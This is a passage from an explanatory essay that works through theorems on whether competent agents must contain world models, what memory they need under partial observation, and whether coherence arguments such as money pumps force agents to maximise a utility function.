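A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point. If it raised its right arm at k = 9, its chance of success would be 0.35, below the required 0.9 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59. With δ = 0.5, it needs only 0.33, so it may wait until k = 10, and the outsider would then estimate the probability at 1. In general, δ limits how far the switch can be from the expected number of successes. With more tries, this distance becomes a smaller fraction of the total, so deeper goals give better estimates. A goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1, because raising the arm takes one step, and each try adds one step for turning the bolt and one for the result.

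The proof uses only goals of this kind, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 tries per goal, the outsider can find each switching point in about six questions by repeatedly halving the range, so all 2,000 probabilities take about 12,000 questions.

### Rare events

At depth 101 there are 50 tries. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For one with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

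Suppose one turn in a hundred shears the bolt off. Even a perfect robot would then choose "at most 0 sheared bolts in 50 turns", because the probability of that is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. It would make the same choice in a factory where bolts never shear, so this test can't detect the danger. A perfect robot would first choose differently at 69 turns (depth 139), and a robot with δ = 0.1 might not do so until 75 turns. If one turn in a million sheared the bolt, the test would need about 693,000 turns (depth of about 1.4 million).

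Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one limited to short goals, may need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. They also hope that people will extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. But a sparse model could leave out rare accidents, which can matter more to safety than all the common outcomes.

The bound is only an upper limit on the error, though, and other goals of the same depth could allow a more accurate estimate. Suppose the factory also has a fair coin, and the robot can succeed either by shearing the bolt on a single turn or by tossing seven heads in a row. Seven heads have a chance of about 0.008, so a robot with δ = 0.1 has to choose the bolt. If six heads are enough, with a chance of about 0.016, it has to choose the coin. These two choices put the probability of shearing between about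 0.007 and 0.017, and neither goal is deeper than 15. But to enforce the first choice, a selection process would have to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 0.8% one, which would take thousands of trials.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is trivial at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that no nontrivial bound is possible for *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Suppose a wrench loosens the bolt with probability 0.9 and a bare hand with probability 0.3. An optimal myopic robot uses the wrench when the goal is a loose bolt and its hand when the goal is a tight one. The same choices would be optimal if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, or if the tool made no difference. An observer could infer from these choices that the wrench is at least as likely as the hand to loosen the bolt, but could not rule out any value of either probability.

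This also helps show where the disagreement with Brooks lies. His robot could turn the bolt a few times and see what happened, but the either-or goals don't allow this because the robot has to raise an arm before it turns the bolt. The theorem therefore applies to agents that have to choose well without a trial run. Richens and colleagues accept that in domains too complex to model in advance, agents will have to learn partly as they act.

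### Extracting a model in practice

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten for each amount of training. They then extracted the probabilities with a simpler algorithm that has weaker guarantees. It offers each agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures and finds the lengths at which the agent's preference switches. The average errors in the extracted probabilities included the following.

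| Greatest goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Each action has at most five possible outcomes, so the non-zero probabilities average at least 0.2, and an error of 0.03 is fairly small by comparison. Going beyond depth 50 hardly reduces the error, presumably because most of what remains is in what the agent itself has learned.

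The agents didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because at every depth each agent failed completely at some goals. δ was therefore 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked. Its average error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals with low average regret, and it fell at about the rate the theorem gives for worst-case regret.

However, every agent in the experiment already had an explicit world model, which it learned from the random steps and used for planning. The algorithm was given only the policy, so the results show that it can recover a model the agent is known to have. The experiment doesn't test whether a system trained without a model acquires one, which was the question in dispute with Brooks.

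### When the environment changes

An earlier theorem deals with new environments instead of new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its regret stays low under a large set of changes to that environment. For optimal agents, the model is exact. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, as well as what tends to occur together.

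The explainer *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. An agent can keep its utility high through many disturbances only if its actions take account of whatever directly affects that utility, whatever affects those things, and so on back through the causes.

Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a pump overheats and a warning lamp lights within the same time step. The transition probabilities specify how often the two occur together after each action, which is all a robot needs to plan. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the robot also has to know that the heat lights the lamp and not the reverse. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't determine the direction of causation between variables that change in the same step.

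*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the causal result to agents whose actions affect their environment. This covers most practical cases, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products.

### Average regret

The agents in the experiment did well on average but not on every goal, and the same is probably true of most trained systems. Nayebi therefore assumes only that average regret over the either-or goals is low, and allows the policy to choose at random.

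Suppose raising the left arm succeeds with probability 0.8 and raising the right arm with probability 0.2, and the robot raises its right arm a quarter of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so its regret is 1 − 0.65/0.8 ≈ 0.19. Low regret therefore limits how often the robot can pick the worse arm, unless the two are almost equally good. To estimate a transition probability, Nayebi adds up the robot's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all k, subtracts a half from the total and divides the result by the number of tries.

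With N tries and an average regret of r, the average error is at most

t/√N + r/c + a term of order 1/N.

Here t and c depend on how far a choice must be from 50:50 for the analyst to count it as clear. If one result must have at least a 75% chance, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. For 50 tries and an average regret of 0.1, the first two terms add up to about 0.39. This is a weak guarantee, because guessing 0.5 for every transition would never be off by more than 0.5.

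More tries shrink the first term but not the second. Some such allowance is unavoidable, because an agent can have an average regret of 0.1 and know nothing about a tenth of its environment. The worst-case theorem excludes such an agent by assumption. Nayebi's version applies to far more agents, but it can't show that an agent knows about any particular transition.

### Why counterfactuals stay out of reach

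If choosing an action counts as intervening in the environment, the transition probabilities describe what would happen if the agent took each action. This is the second level of Judea Pearl's three-level classification of causal knowledge. The third level, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on an occasion whose result is already known.

Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on the either-or goals doesn't generally reveal counterfactuals. The proof uses two environments, which can be pictured as two versions of a setup where a robot presses one of two buttons and a lamp lights half the time, whichever button it presses. In the first version, the lamp lights whenever a hidden coin lands heads. In the other, it lights on heads if the robot pressed left and on tails if the robot pressed right. If the robot presses left and the lamp lights,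 the coin must have landed heads. If the robot had pressed right instead, the lamp would still have lit in the first version but not in the second. The two versions have the same transition probabilities, so the robot would do equally well at every goal in both.

The gap disappears if the result of every action is certain. Otherwise, closing it requires a more detailed account of where the randomness comes from. The gap limits the uses of an extracted model, because whether an action harmed someone often depends on what would have happened without it.

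### Partial models and single goals

A robot arm can stack blocks well without being able to predict what happens when it closes its gripper on nothing. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) derives a model that covers only an agent's *affordances*, the combinations of state and action in which the action does what the agent intends. "Pick up the block" is an affordance when the gripper is beside the block, but not when the gripper is across the room.

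Their theorem allows the agent to fail badly at some tasks, as long as such failures are improbable. Suppose that on each task of depth up to 100, there is at most a 5% chance that the agent's probability of success is more than 0.1 below the best possible. Then an extracted probability has at most about a 3% chance of being off by more than about 0.105. But the theorem assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. This is doubtful for real agents, because a robot that misjudges how slippery a block is will probably do badly at every task involving that block.

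In experiments by Khetarpal and colleagues, a large language model predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. Restricting the search to afforded actions helped the system find solutions. With three blocks, the average search score over four runs rose from 0 to 3.75. The language model served as an explicit world model, so these results don't show that a competent policy must contain one.

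Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the either-or goals unnatural and consider an agent with a single goal, which is to maximise some reward over states. They ask how much someone who knows nothing about an environment learns from being told which policy is optimal in it. If there are n states and m actions, and the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, the answer is exactly

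n log₂ m bits.

There are mⁿ such policies. Before learning anything, the observer treats all environments as equally likely. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of the environments. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state and for all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

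With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy gives about 46 bits of information. But describing the environment takes 1,900 independent numbers, so most of it remains unknown. A single goal therefore requires some information about the world, though far less than the theorem about many goals recovers.

Even these 46 bits are hard to interpret as a world model. The formula gives the same amount for a policy that always takes the same action, like the greenhouse controller that always ran the chiller. When told that such a policy is optimal, the observer learns that no other action would do better in any state. This information comes from the policy's optimality and could not be found by examining the controller alone. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores the information.

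*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result for agents with many goals to random policies and to agents that can't observe everything.

### Does the agent contain the model, or does the algorithm build it?

The robot in the bolt example only raised one arm or the other. The outsider found the switching point and did the division to get 0.9. One could therefore object that the extraction algorithm builds the world model and the robot just answers questions.

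Richens and colleagues reply that the algorithm takes only the policy as input and works unchanged for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions. In a factory where bolts come loose with probability 0.4, a perfect robot would switch arms at k = 4, and the same algorithm would return 0.4. The difference between the two answers has to come from the robots. Richens and colleagues contrast the algorithm with a probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activity. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe, or spread across both.

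This is a good answer to the objection that the algorithm supplies the facts, but the outsider still assumes that the robot is competent. A broken robot that always raised its left arm would produce an estimate of 0 for every transition, and the algorithm would not detect the error. Someone has to establish that the robot succeeds in its actual environment before the extracted numbers can count as facts about that environment.

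Richens and colleagues also give a version without this requirement. It assumes instead that the robot acts almost optimally according to its own world model, and the algorithm then recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. A robot that mistakenly believed the bolt came loose 60% of the time would switch arms at k = 6. This version can help us find out what an agent believes, but it can't show that the agent has a world model, because it assumes one.

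Neither version shows that the model exists as a component inside the agent. *Math for AI safety* remarks that the Richens and Everitt theorem "says nothing about how, or whether, that model is represented inside the agent". Richens and colleagues claim that the policy in their later theorem encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table with the right arm movement for every goal would pass the same test.

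A network that passes the test must contain the information somewhere, since the network produces the policy, but the information need not be in one place or resemble a model. As Harwood and colleagues note, Brooks argued against explicit representations, which does not rule out implicit ones. An engineer can still follow his advice and build a robot without giving it an explicit world model, but if the robot can handle long goals without trying things out first, an outsider will be able to extract a world model from it.

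## What must an agent remember when it cannot see everything?

A silent factory pump looks the same to a maintenance robot whether its bearing is worn or intact. In a *partially observed* environment like this one, the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state. The agent's evidence is its *history*, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. If the robot heard the pump grinding this morning, its history gives it a reason to expect trouble, even though the pump's present appearance does not.

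The proof by Richens and colleagues applies only to an agent that sees the whole state. When their robot chose which arm to raise, the better choice depended on a single probability, the chance that the bolt comes loose. With the pump, the choice depends on a mixture of several probabilities. Suppose that an hour at full speed makes a worn pump seize with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.1. A robot that thinks the two conditions equally likely should give seizing a probability of 0.5. It should give the same probability for a different make of pump that always has a 0.5 chance of seizing, so a bet on seizing reveals neither the 0.9 nor the 0.1. Longer goals can separate these two cases, but they can't reveal every hidden difference. If a bearing can wear on its inner or outer ring, and both kinds of wear have the same effects on everything the robot observes, no bet about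 observations can tell them apart.

Richens and colleagues left partial observation as an open question, and two papers from 2026 answer it differently. Nayebi's paper, published in August in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, replaces knowledge of hidden states with predictions of observations. Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* still defines goals in terms of hidden states.

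### Tests and predictive states

Nayebi's approach builds on predictive-state representations, which describe a system's state without mentioning anything hidden. They use *tests*. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event to watch for, such as "run the pump at full speed for an hour and see it seize". After a history h, each test T has a probability of success

p_T(h) = P(the event occurs | h, the agent takes those actions).

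The list of these probabilities for all tests is the *predictive state*. According to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), the idea is that someone who knows the expected outcome of every possible test knows everything about the system's state.

A few entries in this list can determine all the others. Suppose that a minute at low speed makes a worn pump overheat with probability 0.5 and a sound one with probability 0.1. If the bearing is worn with probability b, then

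P(seizes at full speed) = 0.1 + 0.8b

P(overheats at low speed) = 0.1 + 0.4b.

For any b, the second probability is half the first plus 0.05, so one can calculate it from the first without knowing that pumps have bearings. Updating a prediction after a new observation means dividing one probability by another. At b = 0.5, the pump has a 0.3 chance of overheating at low speed, and a 0.23 chance of overheating at low speed and then seizing at full speed. If the robot runs the pump at low speed and it overheats, the chance of it seizing at full speed rises from 0.5 to 0.23/0.3, or about 0.77.

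*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) gives the general rule. A *core set* is a set of tests whose probabilities can be combined in a weighted sum to give the probability of any other test. The two pump tests form a core set. The core probabilities are a linear function of the *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. The number of core tests required is never greater than the number of hidden states, and may be smaller.

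*Predictive State Representations* (2012) proves that models with k core tests describe exactly the systems whose "linear dimension", a measure of complexity, is k. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop* points out that some of these systems have no model with finitely many hidden states. Predictive states are therefore the more general description, and a theorem that derives them does not imply that the agent has any particular model of what is hidden.

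Earlier work established that a predictive state is *sufficient* for good decisions. Nayebi wanted to show that good decisions make it *necessary*.

### A bet on every test

Nayebi turns each test into a bet. After a history, the robot reports "yes" or "no", the environment carries out the test's actions, and the robot succeeds if its report was correct. Let m be the margin, the distance between the test's probability and one half. The best report is correct with probability ½ + m. If the robot gives the other report with probability w, its regret is

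δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For a pump with a 0.75 chance of seizing, the margin is 0.25 and the factor multiplying w is 2/3. A robot that always reports "no" is right a quarter of the time when it could have been right three-quarters of the time, so its regret is also 2/3. At a probability of 0.51 the factor is only about 0.04, so regret hardly constrains bets that are close to coin tosses.

The same formula works for averages. Suppose a robot's average regret is 0.05 over some mixture of histories and tests, and half of the cases are clear-cut, with a margin of at least 0.25. If W is the average probability of a wrong bet in the clear-cut cases, those cases contribute at least 0.5 × 2/3 × W to the average regret. So W can't be more than 0.05/(0.5 × 2/3) = 0.15.

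Nayebi concludes that good performance selects for an internal mechanism that can answer many questions about future observations. The bound weakens quickly for cases with smaller margins. If 90% of cases have a margin of at least 0.05, the same average regret guarantees only that the probability of a wrong bet across them is at most about 0.31.

### Finding the size of a probability

Correct bets still don't reveal how likely each event is. Nayebi shows this with an environment that can be pictured as a lamp with a hidden setting. Once switched on, the lamp glows green forever with probability r, and otherwise red forever. Whenever r is above one half, the best bet on any event is "yes" if the event includes the lamp staying green and "no" if it doesn't. A robot that knows r = 0.6 and one that knows r = 0.9 therefore make the same bet on every event if both bet perfectly.

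The either-or goals in the fully observed theorem avoided this problem because each turn of the bolt was a fresh trial, so an outsider could vary the number of successes in the goal. The lamp's colour is settled once, so looking at it fifty times gives no more information than looking once.

Nayebi solves this by replacing the option of reporting "no" with a lottery that the robot wins with a known probability λ. A robot that bets well takes the bet when the event is more likely than λ and the lottery when it is less likely. The analyst repeats the offer at K evenly spaced values of λ and averages the robot's probabilities of taking the bet to estimate the event's probability. For K = 10, the values are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the event has a probability of 0.72, a perfect robot takes the bet at the seven values from 0.05 to 0.65 and the lottery at the other three, so the estimate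 is 0.7.

With an average regret of r across these offers,

mean squared error ≤ 2r + 1/(4K²).

For r = 0.01 and K = 10 this gives 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, or a typical error of up to 0.15. More thresholds would help little because the regret accounts for 0.02 of the 0.0225. With a single threshold at one half, the estimate from a perfect robot is always 0 or 1 and can be off by as much as a half, which is the same problem as with fair bets.

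This recovers predictions one at a time. Nayebi also shows how to recover the rule for updating these predictions after each new action and observation, provided that the rule is linear and the analyst can question the agent after enough suitably different histories. The paper suggests that this could hold for agents whose workflows are limited and can be reset. But the guarantee requires very low regret. Even with only two tests, two actions and two possible observations, average regret must be below about 0.006 in the most favourable case, so the 0.01 above would be too high.

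### A memory that merges two histories

So far the robot could have bet well by looking only at what is in front of it. The memory theorem considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Nayebi defines memory broadly, as anything computed from the history that contains all the information in it that the agent's bets depend on.

Suppose the pump either made a grinding noise or ran smoothly this morning, and is now silent. If the robot's memory has no record of the sound, it must report "yes, it will seize" with the same probability q in both cases.

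| | After grinding | After smooth running |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pump seizes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Better report | yes | no |
| Chance of the wrong report | 1 − q | q |
| Regret | ⅔(1 − q) | ⅔q |

The average of the two regrets is 1/3 for every q. A robot that always says "yes" has no regret after grinding and 2/3 after smooth running, and one that tosses a coin has 1/3 after both. The robot can't lower the average without remembering the sound.

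The theorem applies this to a whole evaluation. Let A be the probability that the evaluation picks a pair of histories that the memory merges, along with a test on which they need opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. Then

average regret ≥ A × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

If γ = 0.25 and A = 0.3, the average regret is at least 0.1. With the same γ, a robot whose average regret is 0.05 can merge such histories on at most 15% of draws.

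Nayebi's conclusion is coarser than the Gooder Regulator Theorem's, which required optimal decisions. If the chance of seizing is 0.9 after one history and 0.6 after another, "yes" is the best report after both, so a robot can merge them and still bet perfectly. But if the robot is also offered a lottery with λ = 0.75, it should bet after the first history and take the lottery after the second. By the same kind of argument, merging them then causes an average regret of at least 0.08.

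A robot that looked up its entire history in a table would also satisfy this theorem. Nayebi calls the required memory "belief-like" and claims that low regret forces an agent to *implement* predictive state. The proofs show that the memory must retain certain information, and that an analyst can use threshold bets to recover the predictions from the agent's behaviour. They do not establish whether the agent stores anything resembling a probability.

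The robot can also store the memory outside itself. If it chalks a cross on a pump that grinds, the two histories no longer end in the same observation, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Keeping track of which regime is in force

Some hidden facts last for weeks and affect many tasks. Suppose a factory switches between river water and mains water, and the pumps look the same either way. If a pump runs for a day, its filter clogs with probability 0.8 on river water and 0.1 on mains water. A robot that has noticed several clogged filters this week should answer questions about the next filter differently from one that hasn't.

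Nayebi's corollary on *regimes* covers this case. The evaluation picks a regime and then a test, and the histories that need opposite confident bets come from different regimes. If the margin is at least 0.25, the probability of drawing a test and a pair of histories for which the agent's memory fails to distinguish their regimes when it should is at most three times the average regret. This is the memory theorem restricted to pairs of histories from different regimes. Two other corollaries adapt the argument to tasks that come in separate blocks and to the memories of different agents.

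The paper compares regime-tracking variables to the moods and bodily drives that influence an animal's decisions, attention and learning across many tasks. The comparison concerns how a system is organised, and the paper doesn't endorse any theory of emotion or of what emotions feel like. In a blog post about the result, Nayebi goes further, calling the variables "emotion primitives" and arguing that an agent handling many tasks can't process everything at once, so it needs persistent variables to stay competent.

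The corollary is too weak to support the comparison with emotion. It doesn't assume any limit on processing, and it concludes only what the memory must distinguish when the agent places certain bets. The robot could write "river water" in a log and consult the entry only when someone asks about filters. But fear changes what an animal attends to, how it learns and what it does, all at once. The analogy is interesting because of that broad influence, which the corollary doesn't derive.

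As evidence, the post cites research by the AI company Anthropic on "functional emotions" in language models, and a figure in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that shows something resembling regime tracking. This is suggestive at best, because a model trained on human writing could learn to represent emotions from that writing whether or not the theorem applies to it. Nayebi concedes that it is unclear whether these features work as emotions do in people, and that such structures have not been proven to imply subjective experience.

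### From bets to ordinary work

Nayebi calls the robot's "yes" or "no" a *report bit*, an output with no effect on the environment. He argues that adding it loses no generality, since any agent could commit privately to one of two plans before acting. Agents can do this, but a selection process also has to reward them for committing correctly.

Suppose the robot must keep water flowing for the next hour, either by running the pump or by switching to a spare that works 90% of the time. The pump would keep going with probability 0.25 after grinding and 0.75 after smooth running. The spare is better in both cases, so a robot that forgot the sound would do as well as one that remembered it. If the spare worked only half the time, the robot should use the pump after smooth running and the spare after grinding, so it would do worse if it forgot. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system therefore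 has to find choices in that system's work that serve as the bets. The environment also carries out each test's actions, so the partial-observation theorems cover only how well an agent predicts, not how well it acts.

Nayebi averages over a mixture of histories and tests, the *evaluation distribution*, which raises a similar difficulty. The theorems take this distribution as given, but a working agent's behaviour helps determine which histories it encounters. A robot that oils every pump each morning will seldom see a worn one, so it could have very low regret on its own history and still bet badly in a factory where nobody has oiled anything for a year.

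### Goals about hidden states

Cifuentes begins with agents that act at random in fully observed environments. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise succeeds at least half as often as the best policy on every either-or goal, so an agent can meet a regret bound of 0.5 without knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes therefore requires regret to be at most some δ below 0.5 on every goal up to a certain length, and looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour the other arm. With 50 tries, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.12, compared with about 0.075 in the original theorem for an agent that never randomises.

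Cifuentes also proves that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't randomise. These goals are similar to the choices between runs of successes and runs of failures in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. For example, a perfect robot with a 0.9 chance of loosening the bolt on each attempt could be asked to choose between succeeding r times in a row and failing on a single attempt, which has a probability of 0.1. It chooses the successes up to r = 21, because 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109, and the failure from r = 22, because 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. That switch alone is enough to infer that the chance of success is between 0.897 and 0.901. The number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to their length.

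The proof for random policies needs little change to cover partial observation. A robot with no sensors can still be given an either-or goal about fifty turns of the bolt, because the goal concerns what happens to the bolt, whether or not the robot ever finds out. After raising an arm, the robot can act at random. Every state is reachable from every other and there is no time limit, so it will eventually have turned the bolt fifty times, and nothing it could observe along the way would improve its chances. To raise the correct arm, it still has to know that the bolt comes loose 90% of the time, and an outsider can recover that figure from its choices.

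Randomness can substitute for memory. Cifuentes describes an environment in which two states look identical but require different actions to progress towards the goal. A memoryless agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way never reaches the goal, but one that picks its actions at random reaches it with probability 1.

The two papers differ in almost every other respect as well.

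| | Nayebi | Cifuentes |
|---|---|---|
| Goals refer to | Future observations | Hidden states |
| Required competence | Low regret on average | Regret of at most δ, below 0.5, on every goal up to a given length |
| Environments | Finite, and permanent damage is allowed | Finite, with every hidden state reachable from every other |
| What the policy reveals | Predictions of observations, if the bets use several thresholds | The transition probabilities between hidden states |
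| What memory must do | Separate histories that need opposite confident bets | No requirement |

Cifuentes reaches the stronger conclusion about the environment, because Nayebi's tests can miss the transition probabilities between hidden states. The result requires a selection process with access to states the agent can't observe. A developer who trains robots in a simulator has that access and can score goals that depend on hidden states, but natural selection or a factory owner could do so only through whatever consequences those states have.

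Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on stating goals this way. If goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know how the states change. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best plan. The agent would have to work out its current location, which would require remembering where it had been.

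## Does selection produce a utility function?

A bettor who gives both rain and dry weather a probability of 0.6 will pay 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains and 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if it doesn't. He spends 12 and gets back 10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Dutch book theorem, one of several coherence theorems, shows that only people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability are open to one. Writers on AI safety often cite coherence theorems for a much larger claim, that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless its behaviour can be represented as maximising expected utility. If that is true, selection against waste should produce utility maximisers.

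Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the results usually cited and found none that establishes the larger claim. The Dutch book theorem restricts what an agent believes but not what it wants. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does derive a utility function, from four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- *completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one as much as the other;
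- *transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- *independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of Z is mixed into both;
- *continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

Savage's theorem is similar, but it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Neither theorem mentions dominated strategies.

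The complete class theorem does mention them. Suppose a farmer has to plant before she knows whether the season will be wet or dry.

| Crop | Yield if wet | Yield if dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 |
| Barley | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between rice and millet yields 5 on average in either season, so it dominates barley. Barley is also never the best choice for maximising expected yield, because whatever the chance of a wet season, either rice or millet yields at least 5 on average. If barley yielded 6 instead, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice whenever the chance of a wet season was between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, a policy is non-dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero chance. The theorem derives only these probabilities. It assumes that the agent already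 ranks all the results, just as the farmer's example started with numerical yields.

### The dean's three contracts

Money-pump arguments try to show that violating the conditions on preferences can lead to actual losses. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. He would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant, because the post is more prestigious for only slightly less money. For the same reason, he would rather be a full professor than an associate. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, he has his original offer back and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the process.

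This pump fails if the academic knows all three offers in advance. He can see that, once he holds the associate contract, he will pay to return to the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead him back to the full professorship where he started, so he pays $20 for the assistant professorship and stops there.

Gustafsson's answer is a pump in which the payment comes first. In the dean example, the dean first asks the academic for $20 to leave his full professorship as it is. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. He could keep the full professorship for free by refusing everything, but he knows that he would accept the assistant post if he reached that offer. Refusing the associate post would therefore make him an assistant professor, so he would accept it. This means that refusing to pay would make him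 an associate professor. He prefers to be a full professor with $20 less, so he pays. If adding a penny to any of the options would not change his preferences, a longer version of the same pump can extract more than $1,000,000 from him.

Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps of this kind, and continuity with an argument that is almost a money pump. All of these arguments make assumptions about the set-up. There must be something like money that the academic always wants more of and the dean can take in small amounts. The two must agree on what counts as the same contract. The academic's choices must depend only on the contracts, not on anything that changes inside him as he trades. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions also assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences could escape those three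 arguments.

### Two markets with the same goods

A market has an internal state, namely who owns what, which complicates the search for a utility function. This applies even to financial markets, which seem like the best place to look because traders quickly exploit any opportunity for free money. Suppose Ann values an apple at 2 and a pear at 1, and Ben values an apple at 1 and a pear at 2. Together they own ten of each. They accept an outsider's offer if they can divide the result so that at least one of them gains and neither loses.

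| | Ann is richer | Ben is richer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann owns | 10 apples, 5 pears | 5 apples |
| Ben owns | 5 pears | 5 apples, 10 pears |
| Outsider offers a pear for an apple | refuse | accept |
| Outsider offers an apple for a pear | accept | refuse |

When Ann is richer, she owns all the apples and wants two pears for each, so she refuses to swap an apple for one pear. When Ben is richer, he has apples to spare and accepts that swap. No utility function over the market's total holdings fits both cases, because it would have to rank 9 apples and 11 pears above 10 of each when Ben is richer, but not when Ann is. Yet nobody can money-pump the market in either case, since every trade it accepts leaves both Ann and Ben at least as well off as before.

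Wentworth concluded from cases like this that an agent's goal should output a set of utilities, one for each *subagent*, instead of a single utility. The agent as a whole aims for *Pareto optimality*, where no available change would benefit one subagent without harming another. Markets of Kelly bettors are an exception, because they behave like a single utility maximiser.

The proved version covers systems with finitely many states, no uncertainty and no cycles in their preferences. If the system has no preference between some pairs of states, one can fill in the missing comparisons in various consistent ways, each of which gives a complete ranking. Each of these rankings is a committee member. All the members share the system's original preferences. For any other pair, at least two members disagree about which state ranks higher, so the committee stays in its current state. A much smaller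 committee is often enough, and the two traders above need only one utility function each.

Wentworth only conjectured the version with uncertainty, in which subagents would also have beliefs. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already proved something close to it in 2004, for lotteries with known probabilities. They showed that if one drops completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the agent considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function in some set. Their result doesn't cover subagents with different beliefs about the world.

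Both results establish only that a system can be represented as a committee. A market does contain traders, but a single circuit that sometimes keeps its current setting would also fit that description.

### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has a *preferential gap*, a kind of incomplete preference that a selection function can represent but a utility function can't.

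The money pump for completeness starts with her holding the egg. She can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the same egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and lose a dollar. But unlike the academic, she can also refuse either swap without acting against her preferences. Thornley therefore suggests a rule that she never choose something worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg, she may keep the album but may not take the egg minus a dollar.

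This rule never forces her to choose something she likes less, provided her preferences are transitive and she knows what is coming. She gives up the egg only if at least one of the later options is no worse than the egg. Suppose the rule then forbids option Y because it is worse than the egg, and the only other option is Z. If she preferred Y to Z, then Z would also be worse than the egg, and she would not have given up the egg. The same reasoning works with more options.

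An agent can avoid every money pump used to argue for complete preferences without having a utility function over the things it is offered. But it must remember what it has turned down, so two agents holding the same item may choose differently if they have turned down different things.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth once regarded preferential gaps as harmless but changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to filling them. Their example is a committee of two that has to share a pizza.

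| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with the other two. They keep the pizza they have unless both want to swap it. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy because he prefers mushroom, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni because he prefers anchovy.

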